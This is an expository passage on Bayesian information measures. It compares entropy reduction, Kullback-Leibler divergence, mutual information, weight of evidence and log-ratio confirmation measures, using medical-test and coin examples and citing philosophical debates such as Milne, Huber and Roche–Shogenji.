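If H(T) is zero, the mutual information is zero for every possible observation. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times any factor is still zero. A doctor who gives infection a probability of exactly zero therefore expects to learn nothing about it from any test, and if she is wrong, no result can correct her. This does not show that the tests are useless. For a colleague who gives infection a probability of 0.5, the infection test still provides 0.397 bits on average.

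Lindley recommended reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Evidence can correct even a very small probability. Someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of one in a million and then observes something 10 million times as likely if it is true as if it is false should become 91% sure of it.

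Philosophers call a similar requirement regularity, which says that every logically consistent proposition should have a probability above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument for it by Kemeny and Shimony, who showed that anyone who violates it will accept a set of bets that can lose money but can't win any. For example, the doctor who is certain that a patient is uninfected should be willing to promise to pay £100 if the patient turns out to be infected, and to ask for nothing in return.

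One objection to regularity is that ordinary updating creates certainties all the time. When we learn e and apply Bayes' rule, the probability of e becomes 1 and that of its negation becomes 0. A doctor who has updated on "the sample was positive" can't later take account of the news that the laboratory mixed up its samples. Defenders of regularity can reply with Jeffrey conditionalization, a more general rule that lets an observation make her, say, 95% sure that the sample was positive. She could also update on "the laboratory reported a positive result", which remains true even if the samples were mixed up.

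According to the encyclopedia, another objection is more serious. Suppose you know nothing about how often a bent coin lands heads, and you spread your probability evenly over every frequency from 0 to 1. The probability that the frequency is in any interval is then the length of that interval, so the probability that it is exactly 0.5 is zero. This seems coherent. Some defenders of regularity answer that the probability should be infinitesimal, which means greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number, but this proposal also has critics.

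You can still learn about the coin despite this kind of zero. One toss has 0.279 bits of mutual information with the frequency of heads, but none with the question of whether that frequency is exactly 0.5, because you have already given the answer "no" a probability of 1. For the tosses to give you information about that question, you have to give exact fairness a positive probability at the start.

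Mutual information is also zero if you are already certain of the result, because H(E) is then zero. Astronomers had known for decades about an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit when Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it. The shift therefore had zero mutual information with the truth of the new theory, yet it seems to be good evidence for the theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this puzzle, called the problem of old evidence, for Bayesian accounts of scientific support. Zero is the right answer for someone deciding what to observe next, since observing a fact you already know teaches you nothing, but it doesn't measure how strongly that fact supports the theory.

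## How much a single observed result tells

Mutual information is an average over all the results an observation might have, so it doesn't measure how much a doctor learned from the one result she got. The usual candidates for measuring that are the entropy drop and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Both average to the mutual information, but for a single result they can differ in size and even in sign.

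### Two measures with the same average

The entropy drop is the uncertainty before the result minus the uncertainty after it:

H(T) − H(T|e)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

D(e) = Σ P(t|e) log₂ [P(t|e) / P(t)]

Benish explains the divergence as an expected fall in surprisal. The surprisal of learning that hypothesis t is true is −log₂ P(t) before the result e and −log₂ P(t|e) after it. The difference is the logarithm in the formula, also called the pointwise mutual information of t and e. The divergence is the average of these differences over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities after the result.

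When the doctor screens a population in which 1% are infected, a positive result raises the entropy from 0.081 to 0.258 bits, so its entropy drop is negative even though its divergence is positive.

| Result | Probability of the result | Probability of infection afterwards | Entropy drop (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.207 | 0.043 | −0.177 | 0.045 |
| Negative | 0.793 | 0.0013 | 0.067 | 0.009 |
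| Weighted average | | | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The averages agree for every observation, not just this one. For the entropy drop, H(T) is the same whatever the result, so

Σ P(e) [H(T) − H(T|e)] = H(T) − Σ P(e) H(T|e) = H(T) − H(T|E) = I(T;E)

For the divergence, P(e) × P(t|e) is the joint probability P(t,e), so

Σ P(e) D(e) = Σ P(t,e) log₂ [P(t|e) / P(t)]

which is the joint form of mutual information.

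Both quantities are called "information gain". Schneps, Overill and Lagnado (2018), in *Ranking the Impact of Different Tests on a Hypothesis*, use the name for the divergence when they rank forensic tests by their likely effect on the probability of guilt. Willis (2026), in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, uses it for the entropy drop. He also considers a test that raises the probability of a diagnosis from 10% to 70% far more informative than one that raises it only to 13%. If the question is only whether the patient has that diagnosis, his definition gives the opposite ranking. Both shifts raise the entropy, so the gain is −0.41 bits for the first and −0.09 for the second. The divergences are 1.49 and 0.007 bits, which agree with his clinical judgement.

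### Why the two measures differ

Both measures subtract the same thing, the average surprisal of the hypotheses after the result. They differ in what they subtract it from. The entropy drop starts from the old surprisals averaged with the old probabilities. The divergence starts from the old surprisals averaged with the new probabilities. The divergence therefore exceeds the entropy drop by

Σ [P(t|e) − P(t)] × [−log₂ P(t)]

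The relative entropy between posterior and prior exceeds the reduction in entropy when the result moves probability towards hypotheses that were unlikely under the prior. In the screening example, a positive result moves 0.0335 of probability from "uninfected", which had a surprisal of 0.014 bits, to "infected", which had a surprisal of 6.64 bits. Multiplying 0.0335 by the difference in surprisal gives 0.222 bits, which is the gap between the entropy reduction of −0.177 bits and the relative entropy of 0.045 bits. Averaged over the possible results, the gap is zero, because the average posterior equals the prior.

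The gap is also zero if all the hypotheses start out equally likely, since they then have the same surprisal and it doesn't matter where the probability moves. In Willis's main example, a family doctor considers four diagnoses equally likely, and then learns that the patient's chest pain comes on with exertion, which changes the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy falls by 0.64 bits, from 2 to 1.36, and the divergence is also 0.64 bits, so the example can't show that the two measures are different.

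The entropy drop and the divergence differ most when a result establishes something unlikely. Suppose a perfect test shows that a patient from a population with a 1% infection rate is infected. The entropy drop is 0.081 bits, because that was all the uncertainty, while the divergence is 6.64 bits. If the test instead shows that the patient is uninfected, the entropy drop is again 0.081 bits, but the divergence is only 0.014 bits. The entropy drop can never exceed H(T), but the divergence can.

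### Results that unseat the leading hypothesis

In Benish's example of four diseases, the probabilities before testing are 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. One of the three possible test results changes them to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. These are the same four numbers in a different order, so the entropy is still 1.75 bits and the entropy drop is zero. But the most likely disease is now the third instead of the second. The surprisals of the four diseases fall by 0, −1, 2 and −1 bits, and their average fall, weighted by the new probabilities, is 5/8 of a bit. Benish takes this as the amount of diagnostic information in the result.

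Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, build an argument on cases like this. They consider five hypotheses, the first with a probability of 0.6 and the others with 0.1 each, and several results that an experiment might have:

| Effect of the result | New probabilities | Entropy drop (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| The leader gets stronger | 0.9, then 0.025 each | 1.10 | 0.33 |
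| All five become equal | 0.2 each | −0.55 | 0.48 |
| The second replaces the first as leader | 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 1.29 |

The two measures rank the results very differently. Roche and Shogenji assume that, other things being equal, more information improves our position as knowers. If so, the entropy drop can't be the amount of information, because it is lower for the result that makes all five hypotheses equally probable than for a result that changes nothing. They remark that no sensible journal editor would be less willing to publish the first finding than the second. The entropy drop also doesn't count the discovery that the favourite hypothesis was probably wrong and another is probably right.

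Suppose an experiment combines two of these results, strengthening the leader with probability 4/7 and making all five equal with probability 3/7. The posteriors then average to the prior, as they must, and both measures average to the mutual information, 0.39 bits. With entropy drops, the strengthening result contributes 0.63 bits and the levelling result subtracts 0.24. With divergences, the levelling result contributes slightly more than half of the total.

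Psychologists had already argued about this in 1996. Two years earlier, Oaksford and Chater had proposed that people deciding which cards to turn over in a well-known reasoning puzzle choose those with the highest expected information gain, or reduction in uncertainty. In *Rationality in the Selection Task* (1996), Evans and Over objected that this was "normatively inadequate" as a measure of what knowledge is worth to a person. According to Roche and Shogenji, their counterexample was similar to the ones above. Oaksford and Chater replied in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) that an equivalent measure meets the objection. Roche and Shogenji identify this measure as the divergence.

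The reply answers the objection, which was about what to say after turning a card over, and it doesn't change the predictions. Someone choosing a card doesn't yet know what is on the other side, so only the average matters, and the average is the same for both measures.

The entropy drop is still useful for planning the rest of the work, because it measures how much closer the inquiry is to being settled. After the result that makes all five hypotheses equally probable, a scientist has 2.32 bits of uncertainty instead of 1.77, so she should expect to need more yes/no questions to identify the truth than she did before. The result was well worth having even though it raised her uncertainty.

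The Kullback-Leibler divergence has a problem of its own, which Roche and Shogenji call measure sensitivity. If the amount of information is the distance between the prior and the posterior, there are many ways to measure it, and they can rank the same shifts differently. If we add up the absolute changes in probability, a shift from 50% to 60% is two and a half times as large as a shift from 1% to 5%. By the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the shift from 1% to 5% is twice as large (0.060 bits against 0.029). Only the Kullback-Leibler divergence averages to mutual information, but that is no reason to prefer it unless we already have a reason to use mutual information. Roche and Shogenji look for that reason in the accuracy of forecasts.

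The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the direction of the change, so, as Benish notes, it isn't strictly a distance. A result that raises a probability from 10% to 50% has a divergence of 0.74 bits, while one that lowers it from 50% to 10% has 0.53 bits.

### Adding up successive results

Suppose a patient from the population in which 1% are infected tests positive five times in a row, and the errors of repeated tests are independent. Each positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 4.5.

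| Positive tests so far | Probability of infection | Entropy (bits) | Entropy drop from this test | Divergence from this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.081 | | |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.258 | −0.177 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.657 | −0.399 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.999 | −0.341 | 0.367 |
| 4 | 0.806 | 0.711 | 0.288 | 0.327 |
| 5 | 0.949 | 0.290 | 0.420 | 0.126 |

The doctor becomes less certain until the third test, and then more certain. But if the patient is infected, the doctor's probabilities get closer to the truth at every step. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, a study of how neurons encode stimuli, describes the same effect, in which weak evidence of a rare stimulus at first raises the entropy but makes the posterior "more correct".

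The entropy drops over the five tests sum to −0.209 bits, which is the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end. The entropy after each test is also the entropy before the next, so the intermediate values cancel, and the total would be the same if the doctor had received all five results at once. The total is negative because a doctor who is 95% sure of infection is less certain than one who is 99% sure of no infection.

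The divergences for the individual results sum to 1.03 bits, but the divergence between the first and last rows, 0.01 and 0.949, is 6.02 bits. The doctor would therefore assign a different total to the same evidence depending on whether she received the results one by one or together. This could not happen with a true distance, because the direct distance between two points is never greater than the sum of the distances along a path between them.

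The divergences of successive steps can also add up to more than the divergence of the overall change. Benish describes a person with a 5% chance of cancer. A screening test raises the chance to 30%, and a more accurate test then lowers it to 1%. The divergences of the two steps are 0.467 and 0.446 bits, while the divergence from 5% to 1% is 0.036 bits.

Benish restores the sum by recalculating the value of the screening result after the second test. He calculates the expected fall in surprisal from the screening result as before, but weights it by the final probabilities, 1% and 99%, instead of the doctor's probabilities at the time, 30% and 70%. The screening result then has a value of −0.410 bits, and adding the second test's 0.446 bits gives the total of 0.036 bits. The statistician I. J. Good called this quantity trientropy. It adds up across tests, but it can be negative. In hindsight,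 the screening result moved the probability the wrong way for this person. Benish doesn't consider the result a mistake, because it correctly placed her in a group of whom 30% have cancer.

This also makes clear what it means that the divergence is never negative. Schneps and colleagues prove it with Jensen's inequality, the fact about logarithms that also keeps mutual information from being negative:

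−D(e) = Σ P(t|e) log₂ [P(t) / P(t|e)] ≤ log₂ Σ P(t) = 0

This average is weighted by the posterior probabilities, so the divergence is the improvement the doctor should expect once she has seen the result. The result may still have moved her away from the truth. Of every 207 people who test positive in the screening programme, 198 are uninfected, and for each of them the positive result has a divergence of 0.045 bits even though it made the truth look less likely.

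### Infinitely many possible measures

Neuroscientists have studied the choice between the two measures because they want to know how much a particular neural response tells an animal about the world. In *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, DeWeese and Meister (1999) argued that the divergence, the definition in common use, had "a serious flaw". They preferred the entropy drop because it is additive. Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, reports that they proved the divergence is the only way of dividing up mutual information that is never negative, and the entropy drop is the only one that is fully additive.

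For a yes/no hypothesis, we can explain both results with a drawing if we consider only measures that depend on just the prior and the posterior. We plot the entropy against the probability of the hypothesis and draw any straight line through the point on the curve above the prior. Each line gives a measure of the information in a result, which is the height of the line above the curve at the posterior. Because the posteriors average to the prior, the line's average height at the posteriors is its height at the prior, H(T). The curve's average height at the posteriors is H(T|E). The average gap is therefore the mutual information, whatever the slope of the line.

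A horizontal line gives the entropy drop, and the tangent, the line that just touches the curve, gives the divergence. Every other slope gives another measure with the same average, the mutual information, so there are infinitely many such measures. Similarly, Bezzi notes that any weighted mixture of the entropy drop and the divergence has this average.

The entropy curve bulges upwards, so the tangent is the only line through the point that never passes below the curve, and the divergence is the only one of these measures that is never negative. For the values of successive results to add up, the line must have the same slope at every prior, since each posterior becomes the prior for the next result. If the measure also treats a hypothesis and its negation alike, replacing a prior of 0.2 with 0.8 must reverse the sign of the slope. The slope can meet both conditions only if it is zero, so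 the line is horizontal and the measure is the entropy drop. No measure of this kind is both never negative and additive over successive results.

The choice of measure can change what a scientist concludes. Bezzi models a neuron that fires in only one place as a rat runs along a track. The neuron is silent everywhere else, so learning that the rat is in any of those other places removes all uncertainty about the firing rate. If the rate varies enough in the place where the neuron fires, learning that the rat is there increases the uncertainty, and that place is the least informative on the track by the entropy drop. It is the most informative by the divergence, which agrees with the usual view that the neuron signals that position. Bezzi concludes that the right measure depends on which aspect of the neural code one wants to study.

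Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*, propose a measure of how much each image contributes to the information that a group of neurons carries. They require that contributions are never negative, that they add up over repeated measurements, and that a change in how the neurons respond to one image does not affect the contribution of a very different image. Their measure meets all three requirements, but the divergence fails the last. The measure can meet the first two together because each contribution belongs to an image, averaged over the responses it might cause, rather than to one observed response.

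### Results that change no probability

Both measures are zero for a result that leaves every probability unchanged. Roche and Shogenji mention one way such a result can still be valuable, which they credit to the philosopher James M. Joyce. It can make the probabilities more stable, so that later evidence will move them less.

Suppose again that you have a bent coin and your probability is spread evenly over every frequency of heads. Your probability that the next toss will be heads is 0.5. You then toss the coin 100 times and get exactly 50 heads, and your probability for the next toss is still 0.5. But the 100 tosses have changed how you would respond to further evidence. If you now saw ten heads in a row, your probability of another would rise to 0.54. Without the 100 tosses, the same run would have raised it to 0.92.

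The case is a version of Popper's paradox, named after Karl Popper. Peden (2018) approaches the paradox using the economist John Maynard Keynes's distinction between a probability and the amount of evidence behind it, which Keynes called the "weight of argument". Peden keeps Keynes's term because "weight of evidence" can also mean how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis.

Whether the 100 tosses told you anything depends on the target. If the target is the next toss, the 100 tosses have about 0.27 bits of mutual information with it before you make them, since most of the possible results would change your prediction. The result you got didn't change it, so its entropy drop and divergence are both zero. If the target is how often the coin lands heads, the same result has a divergence of 2.3 bits, because you now think it is close to half the time. That knowledge also makes your prediction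 for the next toss stable.

The result gains you nothing if you have to bet on the next toss immediately, because you would make the same bet with the same confidence without it. But it has value if you will see more tosses before you bet, since it will stop you from reading too much into a short run of heads. Roche and Shogenji set such gains aside by assuming that the results they compare affect stability equally.

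Stability is not valuable in itself, however. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of being infected, then learns that the laboratory has closed and no other test exists. The doctor's probability is now perfectly stable because nothing can change it, but she knows no more about the infection than before.

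## Amount of information and support for a hypothesis

Mutual information measures how much a test bears on whether a patient is infected, but not whether a positive result is evidence for or against infection. Suppose the laboratory swaps the labels "positive" and "negative" on the infection test. The test then comes back positive for 10% of infected people and 80% of uninfected people, so a positive result is evidence against infection. The mutual information is still 0.397 bits, because the doctor reaches the same two posteriors with the same probabilities.

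Whether it matters which way evidence points depends on what you want the evidence for. A detective who wants to know whether a suspect is guilty can use evidence for or against guilt, while a prosecutor needs evidence of guilt. Linguists who study what makes a remark relevant in a conversation have used both kinds of measure, as van Rooy describes in *Utility, informativity and protocols*. Merin measures a remark by its value in arguing for a particular hypothesis. Van Rooy's own measures include the fall in uncertainty about a question.

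### What counts as support

Philosophers say that a result confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, and disconfirms it if it lowers the probability. The word "confirm" is misleading because a confirmed hypothesis can still be very improbable. In the population where 1% are infected, a positive result raises the probability of infection to 4.3%. It therefore confirms the hypothesis that the person is infected and disconfirms the hypothesis that the person is uninfected, although the probability that the person is uninfected is still 95.7%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an older usage, in which evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis highly probable. I. J. Good objected to the older usage in 1968 because it would let us call a hypothesis confirmed when the evidence had just made it less probable.

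One result can confirm several incompatible hypotheses. In the encyclopedia's example, an infection doesn't respond to antibiotics, which counts against bacteria and so supports each of several viral diagnoses. Suppose the prior probability is 0.6 for bacteria, 0.3 for virus A and 0.1 for virus B, and that antibiotics fail in 20% of bacterial infections and all viral ones. Failure lowers the probability of bacteria to 0.23 and raises the probabilities of viruses A and B to 0.58 and 0.19. The mutual information between the cause and the outcome of treatment is 0.566 bits. This single value covers all the causes and outcomes, whereas support has a separate value for each of the six pairs of a cause and an outcome.

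### The log-ratio and the weight of evidence

The log-ratio measure of support is the pointwise mutual information of a hypothesis and a result:

r(t,e) = log₂ [P(t|e) / P(t)] = log₂ [P(e|t) / P(e)]

Good preferred the weight of evidence:

w(t,e) = log₂ [P(e|t) / P(e|not t)]

Good's weight of evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which a result multiplies the odds of the hypothesis. A positive infection test multiplies the odds of infection by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so its weight is log₂ 4.5, or 2.17 bits. Unlike the log-ratio and the mutual information, the weight does not depend on the prior.

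| Prior probability of infection | Probability after a positive result | Log-ratio (bits) | Weight of evidence (bits) | Mutual information of the test (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.043 | 2.12 | 2.17 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 1.74 | 2.17 | 0.145 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.71 | 2.17 | 0.397 |
| 0.9 | 0.976 | 0.12 | 2.17 | 0.163 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 2.17 | 0.019 |

Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, explains the difference between the two measures of support. Both use the probability of a positive result if the hypothesis is true, here 0.9. The log-ratio compares this with the probability of a positive result among everyone tested, while the weight of evidence compares it with the probability among uninfected people. When infection is rare, nearly everyone tested is uninfected, so the two comparisons are almost the same. When nearly everyone tested is infected,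 a positive result is about as common overall as among the infected, so the log-ratio is close to zero.

The log-ratio also can't exceed the surprisal of the hypothesis, because a probability can't rise above 1. At a prior of 0.9, that limit is only 0.15 bits. The weight of evidence has no upper limit and is infinite when the result proves the hypothesis.

Mutual information is the average log-ratio over all pairs of a hypothesis and a result, weighted by their joint probability, so it can fall even when the log-ratio of one result rises. As the prior falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the log-ratio of a positive result triples, but the mutual information falls to a twenty-fourth of its value. At a prior of 0.01, only 0.9% of patients are infected and test positive, so their log-ratio of 2.12 bits adds just 0.019 bits to the average. The most common pair, an uninfected patient with a negative result,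 accounts for 79% of patients, but its log-ratio is only 0.013 bits because the doctor was already nearly sure that the patient was uninfected.

The average weight of evidence reflects how well the test separates infected from uninfected people. It is the average, across patients, of the weight that the result gives to whichever hypothesis is true. At a prior of 0.5 it is 1.81 bits, which is more than the 1 bit of uncertainty the doctor started with, so it can't be the amount of uncertainty removed. At a prior of 0.01 it is slightly higher, 1.96 bits, even though the doctor has very little left to learn.

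### Evidence without a prior

The weight of evidence can be calculated without a prior probability for the hypothesis, so people can agree on it even if they disagree about the prior or have none. In *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, Halpern and Pucella consider a coin that is either fair or double-headed and lands heads 20 times in a row. Each toss is twice as likely to land heads if the coin is double-headed, so the 20 heads have a weight of 20 bits in favour of that hypothesis. But if somebody drew the coin from a barrel containing a billion fair coins and one double-headed coin, the probability that it is double-headed is still only about 0.1%. Before the first toss, the entropy of whether the coin is double-headed was about 0.00000003 bits, and the mutual information between that and any series of tosses can't be higher.

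Mutual information requires a prior, which may be hard to justify in cases such as a security system deciding whether a user is an intruder. Halpern and Pucella want a measure for such cases.

The weight of evidence is fully independent of priors only when there are two hypotheses and each gives the result a definite probability. With the three possible causes of an infection, "not virus A" covers both bacteria and virus B, so the probability that antibiotics fail if the cause isn't virus A depends on which of those two is more likely. With the priors above, the failure has a weight of 1.67 bits in favour of virus A. If we swap the priors of bacteria and virus B, the weight falls to 0.18 bits. Halpern and Pucella therefore use a different measure when there are several hypotheses. They divide the probability of the result under each hypothesis by the sum of its probabilities under all of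 them, which gives 0.09 for bacteria and 0.45 for each virus. These numbers equal the posteriors that equal priors would give, but Halpern and Pucella warn against reading them as probabilities.

### Strong evidence that rarely turns up

Suppose that 5% of infected people develop a particular rash, compared with 0.05% of uninfected people. The rash is 100 times as common among the infected, so finding it has a weight of 6.64 bits and raises the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.99. A positive infection test has a weight of only 2.17 bits. But at a prior of 0.5, the test has 0.397 bits of mutual information with infection, about 17 times the 0.024 bits from checking for the rash.

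The reason is the same as for the otter sightings. Only 2.5% of patients have the rash, so the average mostly reflects the other 97.5%. Few infected people get the rash, so its absence is very weak evidence, lowering the probability of infection only from 0.5 to 0.487.

A doctor choosing between the two examinations should therefore expect to learn far more from the test. But if her patient already has the rash, it is stronger evidence than a positive test would be. An observation can have low mutual information with a hypothesis even when one of its possible results would be strong evidence, so a large likelihood ratio for one result doesn't show that the observation is worth making.

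### Support in both directions

If a positive test is evidence of infection, infection is also evidence that the test will be positive. Molnar (2026) collects seven proofs of this rule in *On the Symmetry of Evidential Support*. The simplest uses the joint probabilities of the four combinations of infection status and test result. It compares the product of the two probabilities for correct results (for example, 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18) with the product of the two for incorrect results (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). Cross-multiplying shows that infection is more probable after a positive result than after a negative one exactly when the first product is larger. The same condition determines whether a positive result is more probable for infected people than for uninfected people, so the two statements are equivalent.

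Molnar adds that when the hypothesis and the result are both yes/no, measures of support can hardly disagree about whether the result counts for or against the hypothesis. Given how common infection and positive results are, the probability of having both determines the whole two-by-two table. Every sensible measure of support then changes sign at the same point, where infection and a positive result are independent.

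When a variable has more than two possible values, its relationship with another variable may have no overall direction. An alarm that sounds when a machine is too hot or too cold supports both of those hypotheses, so the alarm and the temperature can't be called positively or negatively related. The rule still holds for each hypothesis and result taken separately.

If evidence supports a hypothesis, the hypothesis also supports the evidence, but whether the support is equally strong in both directions depends on the measure. The log-ratio between infection and a positive result is 0.71 bits either way. By weight of evidence, a positive result supports infection by 2.17 bits, and infection supports a positive result by 2.88 bits.

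The log-ratio gives two statements equal support for each other, which looks wrong when one proves the other. Learning that a card is the ace of spades proves that it is black, while learning that it is black only raises the probability of the ace of spades from 1/52 to 1/26. The log-ratio is 1 bit in both cases, but the weight of evidence is infinite for the proof and 1.03 bits in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a measure that treats confirmation as partial proof and disconfirmation as partial refutation. It requires equal strength in both directions only for disconfirmation, because if one statement rules out another, the second also rules out the first.

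### Milne's case for the log-ratio

Milne (1996) argued in *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation* that a measure of support should meet five conditions, which only the log-ratio in the title meets. The measure should be positive when a result raises the probability of the hypothesis, negative when the result lowers it, and zero otherwise. It should depend only on the probabilities of the hypothesis, the result and their combinations. If two results are equally probable overall, the one that the hypothesis makes more probable should support it at least as much as the other does. If the hypothesis makes two results equally probable, the one that is less probable overall should support it at least as much as the other does. The support from two results together should depend only on the support each gives in turn, and if the total is zero, the two should cancel out. Finally,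 if two hypotheses give a result the same probability, the result should support them equally.

Huber repeated Milne's proof but replaced the overall probability of a result, wherever it appears in the conditions, with the result's probability if the hypothesis is false. Only the weight of evidence meets the revised conditions. Both measures satisfy the first four conditions in either version, so Milne's argument depends on the last one.

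Suppose you roll a fair die and learn that the number is even. "It is a six" and "it is even" would both make this result certain, so under that last condition Milne requires equal support for them. The log-ratio is 1 bit for each, because each probability doubles. But the result proves that the number is even, while the probability of a six is still only 1/3. The weight of evidence is infinite for "even" and 1.32 bits for "six".

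The log-ratio has a similar problem with irrelevant additions. A positive test raises the probability of "the patient is infected" and of "the patient is infected and a coin in the next room landed heads" by the same factor, so the log-ratio is 0.71 bits for both. The weight of evidence falls from 2.17 to 1.05 bits when the coin is added. Most people would expect a fall, since the test has nothing to do with the coin.

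Someone can still defend the condition by accepting likelihoodism, the view that evidence can only support one hypothesis over another, and that this support depends solely on the probability each hypothesis assigned to what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the log-ratio with likelihoodism, but also reports "some consensus" that there are compelling objections to the log-ratio as a measure of support. Crupi, who wrote the entry, has argued for a rival measure, but the examples of the die and the coin don't depend on accepting it.

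Another objection, from Branden Fitelson, is that Milne's proof needs probabilities to vary continuously, which they don't if there are only finitely many propositions with fixed probabilities. Huber replies that a measure of support should apply to every possible assignment of probabilities, and there are infinitely many of these even for a single hypothesis and result. He concedes that Milne also assumes that the measure's values fill an unbroken interval, which needs a separate defence.

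### Conclusions that depend on the measure

The encyclopedia sets out three principles, each of which leads to a different measure if we accept some common background conditions. The first is a stronger form of Milne's last condition, in which the hypothesis that made the result more probable always gets more support. It leads to the log-ratio. The second is that the support from a result shouldn't change when we learn of an independent result. It leads to the weight of evidence. When a patient from the population with 1% infected tests positive five times, each positive result has a weight of 2.17 bits, while the log-ratio falls from 2.12 bits for the first to 0.24 for the fifth. The third is that, when A and B can't both be true, a result supports "A or B" more than A alone exactly when it raises the probability of B. It leads to the difference P(t|e) − P(t). No two of these principles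 are compatible.

Crupi and Tentori favour the measure that treats confirmation as partial proof. When a probability rises, this is the share of the distance to certainty that the result covers. The four measures rank these three changes in four different orders:

| Change in probability | Difference | Log-ratio (bits) | Weight of evidence (bits) | Share of the distance to certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
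| 1% to 5% | 0.04 | 2.32 | 2.38 | 0.04 |
| 50% to 80% | 0.30 | 0.68 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 3.46 | 0.90 |

Each change counts as support by all four measures. But a claim that one observation supports a theory more strongly than another may be true by one measure and false by another. According to the encyclopedia, Fitelson and others have found that various arguments in the philosophy of science depend on the choice of measure, sometimes without their authors noticing.

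One response is to look for conclusions that hold whichever measure we use. Another is to accept that the measures answer different questions, as the philosophers Alan Hájek and James Joyce suggest. Huber takes a similar view of his own result and Milne's. Each set of conditions describes what a measure is sensitive to, but doesn't establish what we ought to consider.

### Deriving support from information

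We could instead try to settle the choice by starting from a measure of information. Milne (2014), in *Information, Confirmation, and Conditionals*, begins with the idea that a statement adds more information the more possibilities it rules out. Any measure of this information must fall as the statement's probability rises. The two most common are −log P and 1 − P, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) called inf and cont in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*.

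Two measures of the information in a hypothesis t, −log P(t) and 1 − P(t), each yield a measure of how much a result e supports t. The support is the amount by which e reduces what we would learn from finding out that t is true. With −log P, this reduction is log P(t|e) − log P(t), the log-ratio. With 1 − P, it is P(t|e) − P(t), the simple difference. Crupi and Tentori (2014), in *State of the field*, use connections of this kind to treat information, confirmation, entropy and the value of experiments in a single framework.

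Colin Howson objected in *Does information inform confirmation?* (2015) that the information measure that leads to a popular measure of confirmation is defective, while the acceptable information measure leads to a defective measure of confirmation. The examples above suggest why someone might think so. The measure 1 − P isn't additive over independent events such as coin tosses, and −log P leads to the log-ratio, which has the problem with the die and the coin.

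The case against 1 − P is the weaker half of the objection, because 1 − P does add up over statements of which at least one must be true. For example, "the die didn't show a one" and "the die didn't show a six" score 1/6 each and 1/3 together. Anyone who thinks this is the right kind of addition can keep both 1 − P and the difference measure. Crupi and Tentori do not seem to have published a reply, and the bibliography of Crupi's encyclopedia entry includes their 2014 paper but not Howson's.

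The dispute does not undermine mutual information, which relies on −log P as a measure of information, as Howson accepts, and uses the log-ratio only to measure how much less surprising the truth has become. A doctor can therefore choose tests by mutual information and still reject the log-ratio as a measure of how strongly a positive result supports infection.

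## Mutual information as expected gain in accuracy

Mutual information is also the amount by which we should expect an observation to improve our forecasts, if we grade forecasts on a logarithmic scale. Roche and Shogenji argue that this is the best reason for using it, because the other ways of interpreting mutual information either conflict with the idea that information is good to have or allow too many rival measures.

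### Scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once we know the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, counting what happened as 1 and what didn't as 0. If it rains, the score is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08, and if it stays dry, the score is 1.28. The logarithmic score is the surprisal of the outcome, which is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave it. It is 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 bits if it doesn't. Both scores are penalties, so lower is better, though some authors reverse the sign. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the logarithmic score, respectively.

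### Entropy, divergence and mutual information as scores

Suppose again that a doctor is screening a population in which 1% are infected, and forecasts a 1% chance of infection for each person. Her logarithmic penalty will be 6.64 bits if the person is infected and 0.014 bits otherwise. She thinks these outcomes have probabilities of 1% and 99%, so she expects a penalty of 0.081 bits, which is the entropy. In general, H(T) is the logarithmic penalty that you expect your own forecast to receive.

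A positive test then raises the probability of infection to 4.3%. The doctor now expects a penalty of 0.258 bits for her new forecast, which is higher than before. But 0.081 bits is no longer the right figure to compare it with, because she calculated it when infection seemed less likely. If she kept her old forecast of 1%, she would now expect a penalty of 0.303 bits. Updating has therefore saved her 0.045 bits, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the positive result. For any result e,

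−Σ P(t|e) log₂ P(t) − [−Σ P(t|e) log₂ P(t|e)] = Σ P(t|e) log₂ [P(t|e) / P(t)] = D(e)

Each sum on the left is an expected penalty, the first for the old forecast and the second for the new one. Both use the new probabilities as weights. Roche and Shogenji describe this as judging the old forecast in retrospect.

Before the test, the doctor doesn't know which result she will get, so she averages the gain in accuracy, D(e), over the possible results, weighting each by its probability. This average is the mutual information, here 0.016 bits.

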